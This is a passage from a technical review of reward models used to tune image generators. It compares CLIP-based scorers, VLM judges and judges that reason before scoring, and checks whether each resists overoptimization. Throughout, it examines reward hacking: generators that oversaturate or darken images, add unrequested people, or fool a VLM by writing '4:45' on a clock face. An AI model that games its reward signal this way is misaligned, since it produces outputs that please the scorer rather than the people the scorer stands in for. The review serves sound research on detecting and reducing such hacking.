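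A verdict that depends only on position is wrong about half the time. The rates of such verdicts in *TASTE* are therefore equivalent to random error rates of 22% to 44%, far above the 10% in the noise test. UniRM's rates are equivalent to 5% to 15%, roughly the range tested. Deciding which comparison applies would require knowing UnifiedReward-Think's own rate on Pref-GRPO's images.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) records a tie if the two verdicts contradict each other. *SCOPE* (2026), which deals with text, averages the two probabilities, so contradictory verdicts give a result close to one half, which counts as uncertainty. Verdicts that agree across orders do seem to be more reliable. In *When the Judge Acts*, Qwen made the same choice in every order on 46% of prompts, and its gain over random choice on those prompts was about 2.6 times its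 gain on all prompts.

With eight images per prompt, comparing each pair in both orders would double Pref-GRPO's requests from 112 to 224 per step. Based on the times measured for larger groups, computing the reward would take about 12 seconds instead of 7. Nearly identical images would tie more often, and a group consisting only of ties would produce no update, which is the right outcome for images that the judge can't tell apart. However, the check wouldn't catch a consistent bias toward dark images, because the darker image would win in either order.

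## Are they harder to exploit than CLIP-based scorers, and does size help?

Generators can exploit consistent biases in their scorers, so replacing CLIP with a VLM helps only if the VLM has fewer or weaker ones. A few experiments have trained the same generator against reward models of both types, but none changed only the backbone.

### HPSv3 against three older scorers

Ma and colleagues compared HPSv3 with HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward under the same settings in their 300-iteration runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They reported that all four reward models improved the images, but that the generator trained on HPSv2 often added meaningless accessories, objects that the prompt didn't mention, and decorative lights and spots. They saw much less of this with HPSv3.

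The evidence consists of sample images, with a side-by-side comparison covering ten prompts. Ma and colleagues point to four images as examples of HPSv2's exploits, but they report no held-out metric for these runs and no count of the added objects. Their paper also includes a human study, in which HPSv3 beat ImageReward in 87% of comparisons. In that study, however, the reward models only picked the best images over several rounds while the generators' weights stayed fixed, which is much milder optimization pressure than training.

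Even if HPSv3 reduces reward hacking, the VLM may not be the reason. HPSv3 was trained on newer data, including nearly 58,000 high-quality photographs, which could lead any reward model to prefer natural colours and score decorative lights lower. Ma and colleagues also trained HPSv3's architecture on each older scorer's data, so the architectures can be compared on equal data. The table gives accuracy on each data set's own test set.

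| Training data | Older scorer | HPSv3's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% (ImageReward) | 65.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.5% (PickScore) | 70.6% |
| HPDv2 | 83.3% (HPSv2) | 82.3% |

Trained on the same data, the VLM is about as accurate as the older scorers, and the newer data doesn't help CLIP without the VLM. On HPSv3's test set, CLIP trained on the new data reached 63.5% accuracy, the VLM trained only on HPDv2 reached 66.6%, and the VLM trained with the new data reached 76.9%. The large gain needed both the VLM and the new data. Accuracy is a poor guide to exploitability, but given these figures, it is hard to credit the cleaner images to the VLM alone.

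### Does failing later mean failing less?

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 and on UnifiedReward, with the same prompts, learning rate and group size. The images collapsed into oversaturation under HPSv2 at around step 160, earlier and more abruptly than they drifted towards darkness under UnifiedReward. The researchers attribute this to HPSv2's more tightly clustered scores.

Prompt following also differed between the two runs. The table includes a third run, which used the sum of HPSv2's score and plain CLIP's measure of prompt fit.

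| FLUX.1-dev | Before tuning | HPSv2 | HPSv2 + CLIP | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 62.92 | 59.31 | 64.85 | 67.28 |
| Counting | 71.56 | 62.81 | 71.81 | 72.25 |
| Attributes on the right object | 42.25 | 34.75 | 40.75 | 49.50 |
| T2I-CompBench, overall | 48.17 | 46.77 | 49.18 | 50.20 |
| 3D positions | 40.04 | 33.75 | 40.83 | 40.04 |
| Shape | 48.32 | 51.55 | 53.22 | 55.13 |
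| Texture | 62.66 | 66.13 | 64.24 | 67.44 |

Training on HPSv2 made the generator worse at counting and placing objects but better at shapes and textures. Training on UnifiedReward avoided those losses. Training on HPSv2 plus CLIP mostly avoided them too, although neither is a VLM. Much of the damage under HPSv2 may therefore come from rewarding general appeal with too little weight on the prompt. But the combined reward also gives the generator less incentive to exploit HPSv2's biases, so it may have exploited the same biases to a lesser degree. Images from the generator trained on the combined reward were still somewhat oversaturated.

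The number of steps before a collapse doesn't measure how exploitable a reward model is. Suppose two generators, trained against different reward models, collapse at the same distance from their starting point, but one moves twice as far per step. The faster one collapses at step 160 and the other at step 320, although the two reward models are equally exploitable.

GRPO's normalization removes differences in the scale of the scores, but not in how consistently the rankings favour the same feature. If every group's rankings favour saturated colours, the total push toward them after 100 steps is 100 times that of one step. If the rankings are mostly noise, the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to about 10 times that of one step. So a noisy reward model can look safer than a precise one because the generator learns everything from it more slowly, including what it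 should learn.

A fairer test would compare image quality at equal KL divergence from the original generator, as well as the best quality each run reaches before it declines. UnifiedReward might well do better on the second measure, since the generator tuned with it followed prompts better than the untuned one, but this is a guess without scores from identified checkpoints.

A late failure can also be harder to catch. A developer training on HPSv2 would have seen prompt-following scores fall and known to stop, but training on UnifiedReward produced no such warning.

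The Janus-Pro experiments have a similar problem. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* used HPSv2 to measure human preference and the VLM-based ORM to measure prompt alignment, so the two rewards differ in goal as well as backbone. The paper's other alignment reward, the object detector Grounding DINO, is a closer match to ORM, and both led to the same kinds of deformed objects.

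### Larger reward models teach more

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly. They trained versions of RewardDance with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each to tune FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's own generator, Seedream-3.0. Human evaluators scored alignment by checking whether the images for 240 prompts contained the key elements of each prompt.

| Reward model size | None | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
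|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs from its own data | – | 64.7% | 69.4% | 65.4% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy on pairs from public data sets | – | 69.1% | 69.6% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| Alignment score, FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Alignment score, Seedream-3.0 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |

Reward model size clearly mattered for Seedream-3.0, which scored 9.9 points higher with the largest model than with the smallest. For FLUX.1-dev, the smallest reward model produced more than half of the total gain, and going from 2 billion to 26 billion parameters added only 1.2 points. If each prompt had a single pass-or-fail mark, the standard error of one score would be nearly 3 points. Checking several elements per prompt reduces this error, but a 1.2-point gain is still too small to rely on.

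Wu and colleagues suggest that larger generators need larger reward models. When they moved from an 8-billion-parameter reward model to a 26-billion-parameter one, Seedream-3.0 gained 3.2 points, and a version of it about a fifth the size gained 1.8. Another possible reason for the contrast with FLUX.1-dev is that the Seedream runs started from a checkpoint that had only had supervised fine-tuning, which may have left more room for improvement. ByteDance trained both the reward models and Seedream. Because Seedream is proprietary, outsiders can't repeat the experiment in which size mattered most.

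The pattern also held for video. People compared clips from Seedance-1.0, ByteDance's video generator, before and after tuning. For text-to-video, the share preferring the tuned clip exceeded the share preferring the original by 28 percentage points with the smallest reward model and 49 with the largest. For image-to-video, the margins were 29 and 47 points.

These are real improvements in following prompts. Tuning with RewardDance also raised scores on GenEval, which uses an object detector, from 0.66 to 0.75 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.69 to 0.79 for Seedream-3.0.

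But better results with a larger reward model don't show that it is harder to exploit. Human scores were higher after tuning than before with every size of reward model, so none of the final scores shows reward hacking. The larger models may just give more informative rewards. In the sample images, for example, generators tuned on small reward models got the number of objects wrong and the one tuned on the largest got it right, which would make sense if the small reward models couldn't detect miscounts. To show a difference in hacking, Wu and colleagues would need human scores from several points in each run, and the scores under small reward models would have to rise and then fall.

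The human scores also cover only alignment with the prompt. The instructions for RewardDance concern objects, rendered text, requested style and setting, and the paper leaves aesthetics to future work. A generator could darken every image or add an unrequested person to the background without losing many points.

### Reward variance and mode collapse

Wu and colleagues base their claim about reward hacking on the variance of rewards over windows of 1,000 training iterations. Rewards still varied widely late in training with the 26-billion-parameter reward model, but narrowed much earlier with the 1-billion and 2-billion models. Wu and colleagues take the narrowing as a sign of mode collapse, in which the generator settles on nearly uniform images that score well, and the wide spread as proof of resistance to hacking.

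The first inference has some basis. If a generator draws nearly the same picture every time it receives a prompt, the rewards for that prompt must be nearly equal. But a window of 1,000 iterations covers many prompts, and the total variance of the reward $r$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid c)\right]+\mathrm{Var}_c\left(\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]\right).$$

The first part comes from differences between images for the same prompt $c$, and the second from differences between prompts. Mode collapse removes only the first. For example, suppose a generator always produces the same picture for a given prompt, and its pictures score 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the others. Its rewards still have a standard deviation of 0.3, even though it has collapsed completely.

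Low reward variance doesn't prove mode collapse either. Once the new images nearly always beat the reference image, all of RewardDance's rewards are close to 1, however varied the images are. For a reward between 0 and 1 with mean $m$, the standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.5 when the mean is 0.5 but only about 0.1 when the mean is 0.99. A small reward model that gives high scores too easily would produce rewards near 1 early, which might be a weakness but is a different problem from mode collapse.

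Variances are also hard to compare across reward models, because two models can spread their scores differently over the same images. Scoring saved images from every run with one fixed model would avoid this problem.

Wu and colleagues compared two 2-billion-parameter reward models, one with a scalar head and one that uses the probability of "yes". They call the scalar version very susceptible to reward hacking because its rewards vary less, but a scalar score and a probability have no common unit, so their variation can't be compared directly. In a separate comparison of 8-billion-parameter models that both scored single images, replacing the scalar head with the probability of "yes" raised the human alignment score by only 0.8 points for FLUX.1-dev and 0.3 for Seedream-3.0.

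Most importantly, variance can't rule out a bias that all the images exploit. Suppose the reward for image $i$ is its real quality plus a bonus for darkness, $r_i=q_i+b_i$. If training darkens every image equally, every reward rises by the same amount and the variance stays exactly the same. If only a share $s$ of the images has the rewarded feature, the feature is unrelated to quality and the bonus is $\delta$, the bias adds

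$$\delta^2 s(1-s)$$

to the variance. This is largest when half the images have the feature, so an exploit that is still spreading can make the rewards more varied. High variance late in training is good evidence against one kind of failure, a generator that has stopped producing different images. It is no evidence against style drift or added content.

### Similar exploits without a VLM

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* builds its reward model, DiNa-LRM, on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium instead of a vision-language model. DiNa-LRM scores the compressed representation in which the generator works, not the finished picture. It was trained on about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3, the data set used to train HPSv3. On HPDv3's test pairs, its scores matched people's preferences 75.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for HPSv3 under the same test.

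The researchers saw no obvious reward hacking in a short training run with DiNa-LRM, but exploits appeared in a longer one. The short run used DiNa-LRM's gradients for 150 steps and about 38,000 images. DiNa-LRM's own score and the held-out PickScore rose together, both faster than in a matching run with HPSv3. In the longer run, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DiNa-LRM with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO that optimizes only the first three denoising steps. At 576 images per step, this run had used about 450,000 images by step 780. By then PickScore had stalled or begun to fall, and the generator was adding unrequested people and drifting towards an anime style. The training methods differ, so the image counts are only roughly comparable.

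Unrequested objects and accessories have appeared with the CLIP-based HPSv2, and unrequested people with both HPSv3 and DiNa-LRM, so the problem spans three backbones. The CLIP-style vision encoder that Zhang and colleagues blame for missed details might explain why HPSv2 and HPSv3 have similar weaknesses, but it can't explain the added people with DiNa-LRM, which doesn't use such an encoder to process images.

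The training data is a more likely cause. HPDv3 extends HPDv2, on which HPSv2 was trained, and its annotators chose the image they preferred overall. They were instructed to consider criteria including fine detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not only how well the image matched the text. A reward model trained on these choices has to combine appeal and prompt fit in one number, with no label for which of them decided a given choice. An extra person may lower prompt fit slightly but raise appeal more. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports this kind of trade-off in DiNa-LRM, which tends to score images with people higher and to prefer an attractive image with small errors to a plainer one that follows the prompt exactly.

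HPSv3's scores may reflect the same preference. Ma and colleagues used it to score 11 generators on 12 categories of prompt, and nine of the generators scored higher on "characters", a category consisting largely of people, than they did overall. FLUX.1-dev, for example, averaged 11.70 on characters and 10.43 overall. This is weak evidence, because HPSv3 was trained by comparing images for the same prompt, which doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable.

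The loss function is a less likely cause than the data. HPSv3 uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparison, while DiNa-LRM uses Thurstone's model, with a different loss. Both are trained to predict which whole image people will choose.

They also shared a generator in the runs that produced unrequested people, since Kao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 with Flow-GRPO. If that generator often adds people by itself, GRPO has many examples to reinforce. An easy way to examine the data's role would be to take HPDv3 prompts that don't mention people, find pairs in which only one image contains a person, and count how often annotators chose the one with the person.

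If preference data is the main cause, a larger reward model won't necessarily remove the bias. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* found no benefit from larger diffusion backbones. Average accuracy on four test sets was 71.5% with the 2-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 70.2% with a 7-billion-parameter generator and 69.9% with the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev. The researchers suspect that the preference data sets the limit, but they did little to find the best layers to read in the larger models. That choice matters a lot, since reading 20 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium instead of 8 raised its accuracy from 68.1% to 72.8%.

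This doesn't contradict RewardDance's gains, because the two papers measure different things. A larger model can get better at judging whether a picture contains four apples, because that question has a right answer. But if annotators prefer pictures with people in them, a larger model may only learn that preference more exactly. Ma and colleagues have trained HPSv3 with both 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same data. Tuning a separate copy of the same generator on each version and counting the unrequested people would show whether size helps against this exploit.

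## Do reward models that reason before scoring resist overoptimization better?

If annotators' preferences contain a bias, a larger reward model may only learn it more exactly. Another proposal is to make the reward model explain itself. In *RationalRewards*, Wang and colleagues argue that a model that writes a critique before it scores is harder to exploit than one that outputs a bare number. (Haozhe Wang leads this team. Yibin Wang leads the one behind UnifiedReward and Pref-GRPO.)

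The argument for reasoning first is that a bare score combines many judgements into one number, which a generator can raise by exploiting a bias without improving the image. A written critique would tie the score to explicit criteria and to what is visible in the image, making it hard to inflate the score without visible evidence.

The first step is well supported by the exploits of UnifiedReward and HPSv3, but it applies to RationalRewards too. The model scores each image from 1 to 4 on text faithfulness and on physical and visual quality. It adds a score for text rendering when the prompt asks for lettering, and one for faithfulness to the source image in editing tasks. Training then averages the scores $s_d$ over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of dimensions that apply:

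$$r(x_0,c)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}}s_d(x_0,c).$$

The generator receives only this average, not the critique, so any extra resistance to overoptimization has to come from how the reward model arrives at the scores. If visual quality rises from 2 to 4 while text faithfulness falls from 4 to 3, the reward still rises from 3 to 3.5.

### Do the written reasons determine the score?

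A language model writes from left to right, so a score can depend only on the text before it. When RationalRewards compares two images, it justifies each judgement before giving the scores. Training a generator requires scores for single images, and in that format the model gives each score before its justification. After a short passage on what the prompt asks for, it scores text faithfulness, justifies that score, and then does the same for the other dimensions. A score can therefore reflect the justification for an earlier dimension but not its own. Wang and colleagues give no separate format for reinforcement learning, so this one presumably applies there. If it does, much of the critique explains scores that the model has already given.

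Putting the justification first would not settle the matter, because the model still has the image in front of it when it writes the score. Let $x$ be the image and prompt, $z$ the critique and $s$ the score. The paper's derivation relies on the factorization

$$P(z,s\mid x)=P(s\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x),$$

and Wang and colleagues say that this encodes the assumption that the critique mediates the judgement. But the equation is just the chain rule of probability. It holds for every model, including one that ignores its own critique. Mediation needs the stronger condition $P(s\mid x,z)=P(s\mid z)$, under which the image affects the score only through the critique.

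One can test this without training a generator. Take two images $A$ and $B$ for the same prompt, make the model continue from the other image's critique, and record the expected score $S$. The difference between the original scores then splits into two parts:

$$S(x_A,z_A)-S(x_B,z_B)=\big[S(x_A,z_A)-S(x_A,z_B)\big]+\big[S(x_A,z_B)-S(x_B,z_B)\big].$$

The first bracket changes only the critique, and the second changes only the image. Suppose the original image scores 3.4 and the darkened image 3.8, each with its own critique, and the darkened image scores 3.7 with the original's critique. Then 0.1 of the gap comes from the critique and 0.3 from a direct response to the image, which the critique does not limit. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

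The large version of Alibaba's Z-Reward reasons before it scores, but its training also includes losses that correct the score directly. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the score may therefore sometimes depend more on this direct training than on the reasoning. They describe such cases as a minority but do not report how often they occur.

The critiques do seem to contain real information about the images. Wang and colleagues also use them without any training. If an image scores below 3, RationalRewards rewrites the prompt based on its critique, and the generator tries once more. On PICA-Bench, a test of physically realistic editing, this raised the score of the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext from 41.07 to 48.12. A tool that rewrote the prompt without seeing the result reached 45.28. However, these results don't show that RationalRewards' scores follow from its critiques.

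Even if reward models that reason before scoring do resist overoptimization better, a generator could still raise its score by making images that lead the model to write favourable but false reasons. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes a search for an image of an analog clock showing exactly 4:45, where the reward was a VLM's answer to whether the clock showed that time. The search found an image with "4:45" written on the clock face, and the VLM gave it a high reward. A judge that wrote reasons could cite the writing as visible evidence.

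This was a search at generation time, not a training run, and the judge may have answered without reasoning. Splitting the question into several simpler ones and adding up the answers proved more robust. That supports the idea that explicit criteria help, but a model can answer a list of questions without writing a critique. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning did not eliminate GPT-4.1-mini's preference for brightened images.

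### Critiques written to fit a known answer

RationalRewards learned to write critiques from a larger teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B. The training data came from 30,000 pairs of edited images and 50,000 pairs of images generated from text, some of them from HPDv3. For each pair, the prompt included which image people had preferred, and the teacher wrote a comparison justifying that choice. Wang and colleagues supplied the preference because even strong VLMs often misjudge subtle details without it.

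The teacher then received each comparison again, without the human verdict, and had to name the preferred image. It chose correctly for about 72% of the comparisons, and only those were kept, which left roughly 57,600 pairs. Next, the teacher scored each image separately, with the comparison as a hint it could use but not mention in its answer. Finally, Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, learned to produce both the comparisons and the separate assessments without the hint.

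Preference data records which image people chose, but not why. If annotators chose an image because an attractive person appears in it, the teacher may attribute the choice to the composition or lighting, and the student then learns to give that reason. HPSv3 was trained on the same data set and overrates added people, so RationalRewards could pick up a similar bias and give plausible reasons for it. The scoring guide offers some protection, because an image with unrequested changes can't get the top mark for text faithfulness. But this protection comes from the criterion, which a judge that gives only a number could also learn to apply.

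The filter can't remove such a bias. In the consistency check, the teacher sees only the comparison, not the images, and the comparison already contains a score for each image and a winner for each aspect. The filter therefore catches false descriptions only when they favour the wrong image. The 72% measures whether the text supports the human verdict, not whether it is true of the images.

Wang and colleagues ran a control for their training method. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same amount of the teacher's output, but generated that output without giving the teacher the human verdicts. The control model agreed with people on 57.4% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 64.2% for RationalRewards and 59.4% for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the structured critiques produced the gain. But withholding the verdicts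 also removed the human preferences from the training data, so the gain may come from the preferences themselves. Isolating the effect of the critiques would require a control trained on the same preferences without the critique text.

### Tuning text-to-image generators

Wang and colleagues tuned three generators with *DiffusionNFT* (2025), an alternative to Flow-GRPO. Each generator drew 16 images per prompt, and each image's reward became a weight between 0 and 1 according to how it compared with the group. DiffusionNFT adds noise to the finished images and trains the generator to remove it. The loss pulls the generator towards images with high weights and away from those with low ones. The method doesn't need the probability of each denoising step.

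The table compares RationalRewards with two other rewards. MultiReward combines scorers that output numbers without reasons. Qwen3-VL-32B is the teacher itself, used as a judge that can write critiques but has had none of the preference training. The first figure in each cell is the overall score on UniGenBench++, and the second is the plain average of the ten category scores in the same results.

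| Reward | FLUX.1-dev: reported / average | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium: reported / average | Qwen-Image: reported / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.97 / 60.97 | 60.71 / 60.68 | 78.36 / 78.35 |
| MultiReward | 60.12 / 60.08 | 62.55 / 59.58 | 75.61 / 75.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.53 / 64.63 | 66.71 / 62.71 | 80.17 / 79.57 |
| RationalRewards | 70.34 / 67.94 | 70.56 / 65.78 | 82.60 / 81.11 |

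The untuned generators' reported scores match the plain averages to within rounding. Most of the tuned generators' reported scores are higher than the plain averages, by as much as 4.8 points, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the plain averages are right, RationalRewards improved FLUX.1-dev by 7.0 points instead of 9.4 and Stable Diffusion by 5.1 instead of 9.9. With plain averages, the three rewards keep the same order, but MultiReward lowers Stable Diffusion's score instead of raising it.

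The paper's text and results table also disagree about FLUX.1-dev. The text reports that it scored 62.55 under MultiReward and 66.71 under Qwen3-VL-32B, but the table lists those scores for Stable Diffusion. The category scores support the table. This changes the result for MultiReward, which improved FLUX.1-dev according to the text but made it slightly worse according to the table.

Under MultiReward, the main drop was in the style score, which fell from 85.00 to 76.05 for FLUX.1-dev, from 89.80 to 77.60 for Stable Diffusion and from 94.70 to 83.75 for Qwen-Image. The average of the other nine categories barely changed for the first two generators and fell by 1.8 points for Qwen-Image. Sample images from Qwen-Image also get visibly worse under a scalar reward while that reward keeps rising. Together, these results are decent evidence of reward hacking.

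Under RationalRewards, style scores rose for two generators and fell by only 0.2 points for Stable Diffusion. Text rendering improved from 32.18 to 52.57 for FLUX.1-dev but fell from 15.23 to 10.05 for Stable Diffusion, even though RationalRewards scores lettering whenever the prompt asks for it. Stable Diffusion's decline might be an exploit or just neglect. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether RationalRewards' own score for lettering rose as the lettering got worse.

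### CLIP against a VLM, not only numbers against reasons

The comparison with MultiReward would be informative about reasoning if the two rewards were otherwise alike. Wang and colleagues don't list MultiReward's components but refer to *DiffusionNFT*, which reports six model-based scores: CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2.1, an aesthetic predictor, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. The first four build on CLIP; *ReCAST* (2026) documents the formulas for CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2. UnifiedReward is the only VLM, so MultiReward probably consists mainly of CLIP-based scorers.

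RationalRewards differs from MultiReward not only in writing critiques but also in backbone, size, training data and criteria. The loss of style under MultiReward resembles what happened to FLUX.1-dev under HPSv2, and it may be due more to those older scorers than to the use of bare numbers in general. HPSv3 would have been a better baseline because it is a VLM that outputs a number and shares some of RationalRewards' training data.

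The image-editing runs are closer to a fair test. Their scalar baseline, EditReward, is a VLM fine-tuned on human preferences between edits. Each cell below gives the scores on ImgEdit-Bench and GEdit-Bench.

| Reward | FLUX.1 Kontext: ImgEdit / GEdit | Qwen-Image-Edit: ImgEdit / GEdit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 / 6.51 | 4.27 / 7.56 |
| EditReward | 3.66 / 6.88 | 4.25 / 7.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.67 / 6.82 | 4.25 / 7.79 |
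| RationalRewards | 3.84 / 7.37 | 4.38 / 8.29 |

Here the untrained judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, no longer has a large advantage over the scalar reward, EditReward. The two are nearly tied in all four comparisons. This fits the suspicion that much of the gap in the text-to-image runs came from replacing CLIP with a VLM, although EditReward also had preference training, which Qwen3-VL-32B lacks.

RationalRewards still beats both, so reasoning combined with preference training may have an advantage. But it uses a newer backbone than EditReward and learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of RationalRewards on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the backbone of a published version of EditReward. On fixed pairs of edited images, it was more accurate than EditReward on all three test sets, by 1.3 to 10 percentage points. They don't report using that version to tune a generator,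 which would have removed the difference in backbone from that comparison.

The training prompts may also favour RationalRewards. Wang and colleagues selected prompts for which a generator's first images averaged below 3 on RationalRewards' own scores. These prompts left room for improvement on that model's scale, and selecting with another reward model might have produced a different set. The benchmarks have the usual problem that VLMs score generators tuned on VLMs, and no human raters compared the tuned generators.

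### What the reward curves show

Wang and colleagues plot RationalRewards' scores on held-out prompts alongside benchmark scores over the training of Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 Kontext. The two rise together, which suggests that neither model had started to overoptimize by the time training stopped.

It is hard to say how demanding that test was, because the paper's main text puts the tuning of one generator at about 384 GPU-hours and its list of settings puts it at about 16. On the 16 GPUs used, that is either a day or an hour. The difference matters because a short run didn't expose HPSv3's weaknesses either.

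Wang and colleagues also use the spread of rewards to judge whether training is healthy. Under RationalRewards the standard deviation shrinks gradually. Under EditReward it stays high, which they regard as instability, and under MultiReward it is low, which they attribute to an inability to tell good images apart. In RewardDance, Wu and colleagues interpret the same statistic the opposite way, so by their standard EditReward would look safer than RationalRewards.

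### Reasoning in training, a direct score in use

RewardDance's test of reasoning supports a different explanation from the one in *RationalRewards*. Adding written reasons to the reward model's training data raised Seedream-3.0's human alignment score from 81.6 to 83.6. But while tuning the generator, RewardDance uses the probability of "yes" as the score, before it writes any reasons. If the improvement is real, it came from what the reward model learned in training, because the score was computed without a critique to restrain it.

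The two-point gain is also uncertain, because changing only the reference images that RewardDance compared new images with moved the alignment score between 80.6 and 83.6. As with the comparison of reward model sizes, we can't tell from final scores alone which version would have been exploited first.

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, study the effect of critiques in training more carefully. Their reward model for image editing has a scalar head, which learns from preferences, and a language head, which learns to write critiques. Both use the same VLM backbone and train together on the loss

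$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}},$$

with $\alpha=0.7$. The ranking loss is the one that HPSv3 uses. When the model scores an image, only the scalar head runs.

The comparison used the same 200,000 training samples and architecture throughout and changed only the text. GPT-5 wrote the captions and critiques. The last two columns show how much the generator OmniGen2 improved after Flow-GRPO tuning.

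| Text used in training | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench | Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (editing) | Gain on GEdit-Bench | Gain on ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3% | 67.1% | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Critiques of other images | 68.3% | 59.2% | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Critiques written without the human score | 84.0% | 68.2% | – | – |
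| Critiques written to fit the human score | 85.1% | 69.3% | +1.00 | +0.50 |

Every version gives a direct score, so the differences come from training. Critiques that matched the images helped more than captions, and critiques of the wrong images hurt performance, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on more text. The critiques also worked nearly as well when GPT-5 hadn't seen the human score, but in *RationalRewards*, withholding the human verdict from the teacher lowered performance by 6.8 points. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues' model still learns the preferences through its ranking loss, whereas the control in *RationalRewards* had no other way to learn them.

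These results are the best evidence so far that critiques can make a better reward signal, but they don't show that the signal is harder to exploit. The version without text also improved OmniGen2, and Yang and colleagues stopped training before any version failed. None of their versions wrote a critique before scoring, so the experiment can't show whether writing one first helps.

Z-Reward includes both kinds of judge, built on the same backbones. The table shows how well they agree with human rankings on Jin and colleagues' own test set.

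| Training method | Writes reasons before scoring | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human scores | No | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| RewardDance's method | No | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Z-Reward's method for its large judge | Yes | 89.6% | 84.0% |
| Learns reasoning from the large judge | Yes | – | 83.1% |
| Learns only the scores of the large judge | No | – | 88.6% |

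GRPO here trains the judge, not an image generator. The resulting judge does slightly better than RewardDance's method at 27 billion parameters and slightly worse at 9 billion. This may be because, as Jin and colleagues suggest, a judge that explores on its own can't exceed its own reasoning ability.

The last two rows are more informative because they compare two small judges that learned from the same large one. The judge that scores directly is 5.5 points more accurate than the one that reasons, and it outputs a single token instead of about 750. Their training methods differ, since the direct judge learns the large judge's whole distribution over scores, while the reasoning judge gets feedback on reasoning it produced itself. So this doesn't show that reasoning hurts, but a small model can evidently keep most of the benefit of a larger model's reasoning without writing any.

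Jin and colleagues then tuned a generator by following the direct judge's gradients, the kind of training that should find exploits most easily. Over 10,000 iterations, the generator's scores rose for alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Professional annotators also preferred the tuned generator to the original in a blind test on 400 prompts, where its wins minus its losses came to 41.3% of all comparisons, including ties. So a generator can be trained for fairly long on the gradients of a judge that scores directly and still produce images that people prefer. The test compared the tuned generator only with the original, so an earlier checkpoint might have been better still. The study also had no matching run with a judge that reasons, which would be slow and hard to use with gradients.

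### Reasoning mixed with pairwise judging

Pref-GRPO's results don't show the effect of reasoning alone either, because its switch to UnifiedReward-Think also brought in more training and pairwise judging. The same problem affects that judge's successor, UnifiedReward-Flex, which Wang and colleagues describe in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*. UnifiedReward-Flex starts from three fixed dimensions and adds others to suit the prompt, such as storytelling or the physics of a collision. It first learned from critiques by a stronger commercial VLM. Then it produced two evaluations of each pair of images and learned to prefer the evaluation with the correct verdict. When both verdicts were correct, the commercial VLM chose the evaluation with better reasoning, and people checked its choice.

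This training stage rewards the quality of the reasoning, unlike UnifiedReward-Think's last stage. Better reasoning could still have no effect on the verdict, since nothing in this training requires the verdict to change when the reasoning does. Wang and colleagues use the model inside Pref-GRPO, which again combines reasoning with pairwise judging.

### Have judges that reason been exploited?

No published training run is known to show an image generator exploiting a VLM judge that reasons. Few published runs have used such a judge so far, and most come from teams presenting their own. Some results may be signs of exploitation, such as the fall in text rendering under RationalRewards, but none shows the reward rising while an independent measure of the same quality falls.

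The most direct evidence comes from text. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, into judges that reasoned before scoring and judges that didn't. It then trained other language models against each kind of judge and evaluated them with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. All the trained models eventually received very high rewards from their own judges. The models trained against non-reasoning judges got there faster, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. With reasoning judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and then also fell, though by less.

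This supports the modest claim that reasoning reduced overoptimization but didn't prevent it. Part of the difference could come from slower learning, since a judge that samples a new chain of reasoning each time may give noisier rewards. But slower learning doesn't easily explain the higher peak, so the reasoning judges probably gave a better signal. Some doubt remains because the large model used as the standard may make errors more like those of the reasoning judges than those of the others. If so, it would have overrated the models trained on the reasoning judges.

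The result may not carry over to images. In text, the judge reads the trained model's exact words, and reasoning can expose a gap in an argument. If a VLM misses a chair's fifth leg, it may reason from a false description of the image. Reasoning might help more with errors of judgement, such as scoring a colour image highly when the prompt specified black and white, because the VLM only has to compare what it sees with the prompt.

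### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would train three judges from the same VLM on the same preference pairs.

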